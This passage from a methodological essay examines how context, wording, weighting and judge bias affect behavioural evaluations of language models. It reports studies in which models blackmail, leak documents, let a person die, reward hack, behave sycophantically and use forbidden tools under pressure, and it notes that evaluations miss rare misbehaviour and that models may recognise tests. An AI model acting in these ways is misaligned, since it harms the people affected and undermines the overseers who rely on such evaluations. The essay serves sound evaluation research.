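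Their robustness checks covered GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typos, changed the capitalisation, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after unrelated software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated highly. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference (r > 0.99). These checks mostly test wording and sampling, since none gave the model a different task related to the choice.

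A high correlation across outcomes is also easier to get when the outcomes are very different. A model will rank a cure for a disease above a nuclear war under almost any version of the prompt, and such pairs can keep the correlation high even if the model's choices between similar outcomes change with the prompt.

### Five deployment contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in which the model made a choice. The model either got the bare question, which they call the neutral context, or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They named the task in one line before the question, and in another line after it they told the model to carry out the task and state its choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small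 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected over 1.2 million choices.

About half of the choices were between countries. The models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as "better vibes", and two objective ones, democracy and life expectancy. They made each comparison 20 times in both orders. Trhlik and colleagues then used a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test to compare each pair of contexts for each model and trait, 300 tests in all. This test compares the contexts within each of the 105 pairs of countries and combines the results.

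The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons (40% on subjective traits and 31% on objective ones). Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive model, with significant differences in 15 of its 60 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33. These results are not corrected for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about 15 significant results, and there were 111. The test can also miss real changes, because opposite shifts in different pairs of countries cancel out. In a separate test of the countries' ranks, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 76.7% of country-trait combinations differed between at least two contexts.

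### How good are the controls?

The main study used only one wording per context, so these results can't separate the effect of context from the effect of wording. Trhlik and colleagues therefore repeated the country comparisons on Llama-3.3-70B with one alternative wording per context, and separately at five other temperatures. The table shows how often each change made a significant difference in that model.

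| What changed | Choices between countries | Ranks of countries (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 320 of 900 (36%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 40 of 450 (9%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | |

The temperature result is what chance would produce. The first-column result for wording could also be due to chance, since three or more false alarms in 30 tests happen about one time in five. The more sensitive rank test shows that wording has some effect, though a much smaller one than context.

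The percentage of significant results is a poor measure of how large an effect of context is, because it also depends on how noisy the responses are. When the same model had to choose without writing anything first, 41 of 60 comparisons between contexts were significant, compared with 22 when it wrote first. Yet the contexts shifted its preference between richer and poorer countries by less. The differences were easier to detect because its answers agreed more often between the two orders of presentation.

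The preference for the Global North allows a more direct comparison of contexts with wordings. Kerche and colleagues had earlier concluded from over 20 million comparisons, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, that the model systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this preference in Llama-3.3-70B as the gap in average rank between Global South and Global North countries on the subjective traits. A larger gap means that the model favoured the North more.

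| Context | Original wording | Alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Applying the F test from the invented case to these ten figures gives F ≈ 54 on 4 and 5 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0003). The two profiles correlate at 0.98, so the pattern recurs. Most of the pattern comes from the vlog script. Without that context, F falls to about 10 on 3 and 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.02). The correlation falls to 0.77, which is weak evidence with only four contexts.

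The control's main weakness is that the alternative wordings barely differ from the originals. The first line changes from "writing" a Reddit post to "composing" one, and the line after the question changes about as little. Wordings from a dozen different users would probably produce more varied results and a smaller F, but the results would have to vary far more to explain the vlog result. The control also covers only one model. All five models favoured the South more than usual in the vlog script and the North more than usual in the neutral context, but they all received the same sentences, so their agreement cannot rule out a quirk of those sentences.

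The evidence for a systematic effect is therefore good for the vlog script and weaker for the differences between the other contexts. It does not show which feature of the script matters. Compared with a news article, the script is informal, has a different audience and requires the model to write in the first person as somebody else. The model may be predicting what a vlogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

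### How far exchange rates moved

In the other half of the study, Trhlik and colleagues estimated the utilities of 50 outcomes, similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, separately in each context. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. After correction, an outcome's rank differed significantly between two contexts in 21.9% of comparisons, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts.

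The changes were larger among similar outcomes. On the 14 outcomes about saving or extending lives in different regions, the rank correlation between the two least similar contexts was 0.71 on average and 0.42 for Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, two in the vlog script and none in the other contexts. The correlations for self-preservation deserve less weight because that group has only four outcomes, and swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

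Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, with "no change" as the zero point. For each pair, they then divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This figure is less reliable than the results on countries. The largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, even if context has no effect. If sampling and wording alone moved each exchange rate by about 20%, the largest would typically be about 1.6 times the smallest. The wording and temperature controls covered only the country comparisons, so there is no measured noise level to compare with the 2.47. Some of the most extreme ratios, such as 155-fold for the top 5% of pairs in Mistral, probably arise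 because a utility close to zero makes any ratio unstable.

The two papers also define exchange rates differently. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the quantity, and asked how many units of one thing are worth as much as a given quantity of another. The other paper uses a ratio of two utilities. That ratio would answer the same question only if utility were proportional to quantity, and on a logarithmic curve it isn't. We therefore can't infer from the 2.47 that ten American lives per Japanese life would become four or 25 in another context. The 2.47 is still a reason for caution about that rate, because on a logarithmic curve even a small shift in utility can multiply it.

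The two studies agree that a model ranks very different outcomes in much the same order whatever the prompt, but not on whether comparisons between more similar outcomes are properties of the model. Trhlik and colleagues have the better evidence on this because the earlier robustness checks never varied the task, though a study with a dozen varied wordings per context would be more convincing.

### When is a change "mere wording"?

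The procedure requires the evaluator to decide beforehand which prompts share a context. Researchers decide this very differently. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) count typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in a judge's instructions as noise, but treat a full paraphrase as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. Mazeika and colleagues count a translation into Arabic as the same question. Khan and colleagues go further and call a change from hiring manager to job applicant trivial.

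The number of words changed in a prompt is a poor guide to whether the change is only noise. Replacing "a stranger" with "your child" changes two words of a dilemma about smuggling illegal medicine, but most people would see a different moral situation. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people and found that changes that brought the affected person closer raised support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points. Translating a prompt changes every word and may leave the situation the same, although the model can also infer from the language where the user probably lives.

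To tell noise from an effect of context, an evaluator can ask whether the change in the prompt gives a reader new information about the situation. Changes in politeness are often ambiguous by this test. "I might be mistaken, but wasn't it the other drug?" is more polite than "Wrong, it was the other drug", but it also shows that the user is less certain, and a model has good reason to give less weight to an uncertain objection. An evaluator who wants to vary only politeness has to keep the user's stated confidence the same. Hypothetical framing, which made models more sycophantic in the five-day project, is less ambiguous, because the reader learns from it that nobody will act on the answer.

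Asking people whether two prompts describe the same situation can help, but it doesn't settle every case. People may agree that rudeness is irrelevant to a medical fact and still give in more often to a rude objection. Statistical tests can't settle the matter either, though they can show that a model gives in to polite and blunt objections at different rates and that the difference recurs in new sentences. Typos may pass the same test, since they often lower accuracy across many questions, yet few people would say that a typo changes the situation.

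How the evaluator handles differences in wording affects the results. Suppose half of the 12 wordings in each context of the invented case are polite and half are blunt, and politeness lowers the rate by 10 points. If this difference adds to the observed variance of 0.012 between wordings and the evaluator treats it as part of the wording, that variance rises to about 0.0147 and F falls from 10 to about 8. If the evaluator instead happens to write polite objections for the layperson and blunt ones for the physician, the effect of politeness will look like an effect of the user's profession.

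When it is unclear whether a feature such as politeness belongs to the context or the wording, the evaluator can vary it separately, with several polite and several blunt wordings in every context. In the invented case, this gives 30 wordings of each kind, and the difference between the polite and blunt rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points, small enough to detect a 10-point effect reliably. Readers who consider politeness part of the context can look at the two rates separately, and those who consider it mere wording can average them.

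## What an average over contexts says about a model

An average over contexts describes a model well if the model behaves much the same in all of them, or if the reader cares about the mix of contexts the evaluator tested. Otherwise it can mislead, however precisely the evaluator measures it. Psychologists argued for decades about whether an average over situations describes a person, and much of what they worked out applies to language models.

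### The dispute about people

For much of the twentieth century, personality psychologists treated traits such as honesty as general tendencies and differences between situations as noise. On that view, the people who are most honest in one situation should also be the most honest in others. Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between questionnaires and behaviour, rarely exceeded about 0.30. In Newcomb's 1929 study of boys at a summer camp, the average correlation across situations was about 0.14. Mischel recalled decades later that he had upset people by proposing that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

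Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single piece of behaviour is a poor measure, just as a single question makes a poor exam. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. Correlations between two single days were mostly below 0.30, while correlations between averages over about two weeks were often around 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts an increase of this size. If single days correlate at 0.25, averages of twelve days should correlate at 0.80. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, studied 42 people on 3,512 occasions and also found that averages were consistent while single responses rarely were.

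Mischel and Peake replied in 1982 that averaging over occasions had shown people to be stable over time, which is different from being consistent across situations. They had observed 63 college students on 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as attending lectures and handing in assignments on time.

| Average correlation across students | Single occasions | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
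| Same behaviour at different times | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Different behaviours | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging more than doubled the first correlation but barely changed the second. Dividing 0.13 by 0.65 corrects for the noise that remains in the averages, so the correlation between different behaviours would have been about 0.20 even with unlimited occasions.

Epstein responded in *The stability of confusion* (1983), and the argument went on for years, partly because the two sides cared about different quantities. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 19 behaviours that correlate at 0.13 has a reliability of 0.74. That average can rank students fairly dependably on overall conscientiousness, but it is little help in predicting whether a student who attends lectures also hands in work on time.

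Newer data on people show a similar balance. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built psychological profiles from three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users and found that only 26% to 28% of the variance was between users. The researchers attribute the rest mainly to context, but it also includes measurement error. That error may be large, because their two methods of extracting profiles correlated at only 0.06 on average for the same trait.

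In 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Wright found that some of the variation in children's behaviour between situations is stable. Observers at a summer camp recorded how children behaved in five recurring situations, such as when a peer teased them or an adult praised them. The researchers calculated how much more or less verbally aggressive each child was than the other children in each situation, and called the resulting pattern an if-then profile. They did this for two separate sets of occasions, and a child's two profiles correlated at 0.47 on average. One child might be unusually aggressive towards adults who give warnings and unusually calm with peers who tease, while another shows the opposite pattern. Two children with opposite profiles can have the same average, so they can't always be told apart by their averages alone.

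### How far the parallel holds

In a behavioural evaluation, contexts correspond to situations, and a new wording with a new sample corresponds to a new occasion. The components of the invented example in the first section produce the same pattern as Mischel and Peake's table. Averaging over 100 wordings per context raises the correlation between responses to the same context from 0.15 to 0.95, but it raises the correlation between responses to different contexts only from 0.05 to 0.32.

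An if-then profile corresponds to the model-by-context component. If an evaluator used ten wordings per context to measure how far each model differs from the others in each context, the profiles from two separate sets of wordings would correlate at 0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.017), or 0.54.

The example also shows why a good average can predict single responses badly. When all models answer the same prompt, the correlation between a model's true rate and its response is only √(0.010 ÷ 0.200), or 0.22. The correlation rises to √(0.010 ÷ 0.030), or 0.58, with the model's rate in one context, and to 0.91 with its rate over ten contexts. Low correlations with single responses, like those Mischel collected, can therefore occur even when individuals really differ.

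The parallel is weaker in other respects. Each of Epstein's days brought a somewhat different mix of situations from the same person's life, so averaging over days falls somewhere between averaging over wordings and averaging over contexts. People also choose many of their situations, and someone who spends every week in the same office may look consistent because the office stays the same. An evaluator avoids this self-selection by giving every model the same prompts. But if a score hardly changes when the evaluator reruns a fixed set of prompts, it may be stable because the prompts stay the same.

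People also remember earlier occasions, whereas separate conversations with a model usually share only the model itself. The errors in a model's samples are therefore closer to independent, as the Spearman-Brown formula assumes. But psychologists can study hundreds of people, while evaluators often compare about a dozen models, some of them closely related, so evaluators' estimates of how models differ across contexts are much rougher.

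### The same average with different weights

Suppose an evaluator measures how often two models abandon a correct answer in four contexts. Model A gives in 30% of the time in each context. Model B rarely gives in, except on questions about drug doses, where it always does.

| Context | Model A | Model B | Weight in a general chatbot | Weight in a hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
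| Schoolwork | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Programming | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Drug doses | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

A scores 0.30 under all three weightings. With equal weights, B also scores 0.30. With the chatbot's weights, B scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.019 + 0.01, or about 0.07, and looks much less sycophantic than A. With the hospital's weights, B scores 0.72 and looks more than twice as sycophantic as A. If the other three contexts share the remaining weight equally, B scores higher than A when drug doses make up more than a quarter of the total weight.

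The score therefore depends on a choice of weights, even if nobody discussed it. A plain average over prompts weights each context by the number of prompts it contains. An evaluator who writes 50 prompts about everyday facts and five about drug doses gives the first context ten times the weight of the second.

The right weights depend on the claim. To estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour, an evaluator should weight contexts by how often they come up in use. To estimate harm, the evaluator also has to multiply by how bad the behaviour is in each context. Suppose giving in does 100 units of harm when the question is about a drug dose and 1 unit otherwise. For the general chatbot, the expected harm per conversation is then 0.60 for A and 1.06 for B, so B does more harm even though it gives in less than a quarter as often. Readers can work out these figures from the four separate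 rates, but not from the 0.30 alone.

Unequal weights also reduce reliability when the contexts represent a larger set, because a few contexts dominate the score. The effective number of contexts, which replaces C in the model-by-context term of the general formula, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 4 with equal weights, 2.8 with the chatbot's weights and 1.9 with the hospital's. If the four contexts are the only ones of interest, they are fixed and unequal weights don't cause this loss of reliability.

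Readers can spot a model like B if the standard error is calculated from the four rates, because it is then 23 points for B and about zero for A. Calculating it as if all responses were independent gives the same small value for both models.

### How differently models respond to contexts

Most real models probably fall somewhere between A and B. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimated how much of the pattern across contexts is specific to each model. They ran nine evaluations on six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models, testing the frontier models both with and without reasoning. Each evaluation is divided into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each academic subject is a condition with its own rate.

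For each model, they calculated the correlation r between its rates across conditions and the average rates of the other models. They also estimated a noise ceiling c, the highest correlation that a perfect prediction could reach given the noise in the measured rates. The model-specific share of the reliable variation is then:

share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

If r is 0.72 and c is 0.90, their ratio is 0.80 and the share is 0.36. On a plain knowledge test, the share was about 0.04, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, where a model can pick an answer that earns more points than the one it believes is right. It was 0.62 for the use of forbidden tools under pressure and 0.76 for demographic bias. The highest share, about 0.97, came from a test where the model acts as an airline's agent and a customer keeps demanding something against the airline's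 policy.

The share compares the model-by-context component with the context main effect. It does not measure the model component, because a model's overall level does not affect correlations. In the invented example, the model-by-context component and the context main effect are both 0.020, so the share is 0.50. An evaluator who compared one model with the average of only five others would get 0.58 even without noise, because that average still contains some of the five models' peculiarities. Blandfort and Pawar likewise warn that the estimates depend on which models are in the pool, and they use the estimates mainly to rank the evaluations. The figure for the airline test also rests on only seven conditions per model.

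A low share means that the same conditions lead most models to misbehave. These shared effects cancel when an evaluator compares models on the same prompts. A high share means that the conditions that cause misbehaviour differ from model to model, as in the airline test, so knowing where one model misbehaves doesn't help to find where another does. The ranking of models may still be reliable if their overall levels differ enough, but the share doesn't measure those differences.

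### Do scores carry over to new prompts?

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether a model's behaviour in new scenarios predicts its behaviour in the original ones. GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from a short description of each condition, and a judge model graded the responses. Across conditions, the rates in the new scenarios correlated with the original rates at only +0.14 on average. The correlation was −0.15 for reward hacking, +0.29 for sycophancy and highest, at +0.56, for agentic misalignment, a set of scenarios in which a model working as an autonomous agent can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The rates in the new scenarios were also, on average, 11 points lower than the original rates.

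Showing GPT-5.5 the exact prompts first didn't help. The average correlation was +0.11, and on agentic misalignment it fell to +0.27. The generated scenarios reproduced the format of the originals, an inbox full of emails, but rarely the pressure that led models to misbehave. In the scenario where someone may die, models behaved well in nearly all of the imitations, although they had misbehaved in up to 85% of responses to the original.

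These results come from a single generator and concern which conditions are worst for a given model, so they don't show whether the ranking of models by average score would change. But they suggest that two evaluators using the same written description can end up with prompts that trigger quite different behaviour, which makes it hard to say what wider population of prompts either set represents.

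Other models' average rates on the original conditions correlated with a model's own rates at +0.53, while the model's predictions of its own behaviour correlated at only +0.04. When an evaluator can't test a model in some context, results from other models in that context may therefore be more useful than the model's own account. In the airline test, however, the correlation with other models was −0.09.

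Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead try to construct a score that doesn't depend on the mix of prompts. They give each question an "ideal band", the range of propensity levels at which a model should answer it well, and find the level θ that best explains which questions the model got right. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1.

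The probability of success is:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first σ falls towards 0 when a model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The number a sets how steep the edges are, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the edges steeper for narrow bands, so here a base steepness of 1 becomes 1.65. A model in the middle of the band, at −1, succeeds every time. The probability of success falls to 90% at 0, 54% at the upper limit of 1, and 17% at 2.

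If an evaluator adds harder questions with narrower bands, the model's plain average success rate falls, but the estimate of θ should stay about the same. However, the method assumes that one number describes the model in every context. This assumption fails for Model B, because its answers about drug doses would imply a very different θ from its answers about schoolwork, and a single estimate would fall between the two.

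Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks, but the gain in prediction is small. They trained classifiers to predict whether each of 12 models would answer a question correctly, using six public benchmarks not designed around a propensity. Another model, GPT-4.1, annotated the questions for the propensities they involve. Adding these annotations to 18 annotations of required capabilities raised AUROC by an average of 0.019 on a benchmark left out of the training data (p = 0.0068). AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so the classifiers correctly ordered about two more pairs per hundred. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not significant.

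The classifiers used annotations of the questions, not a model's estimated θ, and they predicted correct answers instead of misbehaviour. The result is decent evidence that describing prompts by the propensities they involve helps, but only indirect evidence that a propensity score from one set of prompts applies to another.

### Contexts that an evaluation leaves out

The deployment contexts in the previous section changed the task, but text unrelated to the task can also shift behaviour. Some psychologists have reported that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in four models by inserting a short, unrelated story before each moral choice, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell.

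Unpleasant stories made models more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule. The experiment used ten different stories of each kind, so the effect is unlikely to come from the wording of any one story. In Llama-3.2-3B, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by over 30% on average, even when the right choice was obvious. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it in that model too. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% in any model, so most of the 30% came from having any story in the prompt. GPT-4.1 changed much less, and many of its shifts were not significant. The other three models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the large effects may not apply to frontier models.

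A benchmark that presents hundreds of dilemmas without any preceding text tests a model in only one narrow context. Its average may not describe how the model responds to the same dilemmas halfway through a long conversation.

Personality questionnaires show the same contrast between repeating a prompt and changing its context. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave four models and two agent frameworks a standard personality questionnaire, first with a neutral prompt and then in 12 situations, including a bar, a workplace, a divorce and the loss of a job. With the neutral prompt, answers barely varied over five repeats. Placing GPT-4o-mini in different locations typically lowered its conscientiousness score by about 2 points out of 60. When the agent framework AutoGen ran the same model, the score fell by almost 20 points in several locations. The five repeats showed stability in Mischel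 and Peake's sense, but they did not test consistency across situations.

These are self-descriptions, and the prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so a model that answered like an unemployed person was arguably following instructions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) also measured behaviour. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, then observed them in that task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Answers about broad personality traits correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at 0.07 at most. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours.

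Asking a model to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to make it adopt that policy. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour largely disappeared for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour did not recur across sessions under matched settings, while implicit bias recurred almost perfectly and honesty partly. Kocielnik and colleagues infer that training makes some behaviours stable, while the immediate conversation determines others. Their correlations compare different settings of one model, so they don't show whether the most sycophantic models would stay the most sycophantic in new contexts.

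Some tendencies do seem to span contexts. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found features inside an 8-billion-parameter model that correspond to personality traits. Strengthening or weakening one of these features shifted the model's choices in the expected direction across many everyday situations. A common internal cause of this kind would justify averaging over contexts, but the experiment used artificial interventions on one model, so it can't show how much of the difference between models comes from such causes.

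### Rare behaviours

An average is least informative about behaviour that occurs only in unusual contexts. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of responses in every context, and another misbehaves in every response in 1% of contexts and never in the rest. Both have a true rate of 1%. An evaluator who draws 300 samples in one ordinary context has a 95% chance of seeing the first model misbehave and no chance of seeing the second do so. The second model is also easier to exploit, because anyone who finds one of those contexts can produce the behaviour at will.

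Adding contexts in which a model behaves well lowers its average rate of misbehaviour without making the model safer. A model that always misbehaves in one context scores 25% if the evaluation has three other contexts in which it never misbehaves, and 1% if there are 99.

A behaviour that scores zero in an evaluation may still occur. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero cases in 1,000 samples are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. Kaur's figure of 299 prompts for a rate of 1% comes from the same calculation.

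In Blandfort and Pawar's tests of agentic misalignment, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano each showed no misalignment in 24 conditions with 20 samples per condition. For each model, the 480 samples give an upper limit of about 0.6% on the average rate across conditions, but the 20 samples in any single condition give an upper limit of 14% on the rate there. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time in one condition would still have a 12% chance of showing no misalignment in its 20 samples.

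The limit is also much weaker for untested contexts. If the 24 conditions were drawn independently from a larger set of contexts, the models might still misbehave in up to about 12% of that set. Even this figure is optimistic, because the conditions are variants of just three scenarios. Drawing more samples from the same conditions would tighten the 14% limit but not the 12% one.

Blandfort and Pawar excluded the three models from their analysis of this evaluation because the zeros left no variation between conditions to predict. Models that all score zero also can't be ranked, even though one model's true rate might be one in a thousand and another's one in a million.

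When all of a model's responses look harmless, evaluators can still learn more by estimating how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), using either the probabilities the model assigns to a particular output or repeated sampling. The probability of a harmful response is tiny for most prompts but much higher for a few. The highest values rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers could fit the trend on a small set of prompts and extrapolate to a much larger one. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or seeking power.

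The method replaces the average with the upper tail of the distribution, which contains the prompts most likely to cause harm. It still assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If none of the test prompts are about drug doses, the trend fitted to them won't reveal the risk from model B.

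## Errors that all prompts share

The errors in the previous sections vary between prompts or contexts, so an evaluator can reduce them by testing more of either. Other errors are the same on every prompt. For example, a judge may score one model too leniently throughout, or a model may recognise the whole evaluation as a test and behave better. Averaging does not reduce these errors, and they can make an evaluation look more reliable than it is. A related problem is that an average over prompts that cover several behaviours can be reliable without having a clear meaning.

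### A bias in the signal term

A model's average score over k prompts has three parts:

score = T + b + e

T is the model's true rate, b is a bias that stays the same on every prompt, and e is the average of the errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If b is equal for all models, it shifts their scores but leaves the differences between them unchanged, whereas a b that differs between models can change their ranking.

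The usual estimates of reliability can't detect such a bias. Split halves, Cronbach's alpha and reruns with new prompts all check whether different prompts give similar results, and b is as constant across prompts as T is. Suppose T has variance S across models, b has variance B, and the two are unrelated. Then:

measured reliability = (S + B) ÷ (S + B + E/k)

share due to true rates = S ÷ (S + B + E/k)

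In the invented example, S is 0.010 and E is 0.190. If B is 0.005, the bias typically moves a model's score by 7 points. With 100 prompts, the bias raises measured reliability from 0.84 to 0.89, but only 0.59 of the variance in scores now comes from true rates. With unlimited prompts, measured reliability reaches 1, but the share of variance from true rates reaches only 0.67.

A bias can also lower measured reliability. If it moves every model's score halfway towards the average, the expected ranking is still correct, but reliability with 100 prompts falls to 0.57. This is the same reliability as for the more similar models earlier.

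Stanford AIMS Lab warns that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias. To find this bias, the evaluator has to change its cause, such as the judge or the realism of the prompts, and see whether some models' scores change more than others'.

### Judges that favour some models

When one judge scores every response, its leniency towards particular models is a bias of this kind. Generalizability theory gives it a component of its own, model-by-judge or s_mj, which adds s_mj/J to the error when J judges score everything. The number of prompts does not appear in this term. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can therefore only approach:

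s_m ÷ (s_m + s_mj)

*Ask Which, Not How Good* measured this ceiling using about 350,000 judgments. Nine judge models scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5 on three public benchmarks of response quality. The nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge served by a different provider. The table shows the ceiling for one judge, estimated with and without those three judges.

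| Benchmark | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

With a single judge, even a current one, reliability on MT-Bench would not exceed an estimated 0.798 however many items were used, whereas five judges would reach 0.80 with 30 items. The estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.68 to 0.87), but any ceiling below 1 makes extra items less and less useful as reliability approaches it.

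Changing the judge's instructions can help more than adding judges. In a matched comparison on MT-Bench, replacing a generic scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. With 30 items, the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two responses was better, instead of asking for a score, gave a ceiling of 0.986, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems. In pairwise judging, a system won 8.6 points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to judge each pair in both orders.

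These benchmarks measure general quality. A judge that only decides whether a model abandoned its answer probably has less room to favour particular models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* supports this, reporting that rewriting the scoring instructions in countable terms cut disagreement among strong judges by 85%, though it barely helped a weak one.

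### When several judges share a bias

Averaging judges reduces only the leniency that is specific to each judge. Suppose the bias variance is 0.005, of which 0.002 is specific to each judge and 0.003 is shared by all judges. Averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.003 + 0.002/5 = 0.0034, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 0.003. Comparing the judges would not reveal the shared variance, because s_mj would come out as 0.002 and the shared 0.003 would count as a real difference between models.

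A preference for long answers may be a bias that all prompts share. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, response length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so this may not all be bias. But on a separate set of items with explicit limits on format and length, the correlation between length and score disappeared.

The same paper compared judges with human experts on summaries of news articles. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving before the panel reached its largest size.

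*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

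In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Several votes from one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes from the same Qwen3 model correlated at 0.94 or more on one dataset, so any number of votes from that model would be worth at most 1.06 independent votes.

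These figures show that agreement between judges is weak evidence that the judges are right, but they don't measure how much the judges share a leniency towards particular models. They concern mistakes on individual items, which can distort a comparison of models less than shared leniency does. If judges make the same mistake about every model's response to an item, it cancels out in the comparison, and mistakes that favour different models on different items average out.

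All responses also share the judge's prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote five versions of each judge prompt, and human reviewers mostly agreed that the versions described the same evaluation. When a judge was given the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature near zero, its verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 on the main tasks, and in some settings the models' ranking reversed. An evaluator who uses only one judge prompt would see the agreement between repeated runs but not the disagreement between wordings. Combining verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable.

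An evaluator can check for leniency by having people label a random sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them. For each model, the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels estimates b. If the judge and the humans disagree on 10% of responses, 200 labels per model give this estimate a standard error of about 2.2 points, small enough to detect a bias of 7 points. A single agreement figure pooled across models, such as the kappa of 0.866 in the medical study, does not rule out that the judge favours one model.

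Human labels also require a clear criterion. On the news summaries, experts disagreed more than the judge models did about which systems were better, relative to the differences between systems. A cheaper first check is to have a second judge from another model family score the same responses. If the gap between the two judges' scores differs from model to model, at least one judge is biased towards some models, but a constant gap doesn't rule out a shared bias.

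### Models that recognise the test

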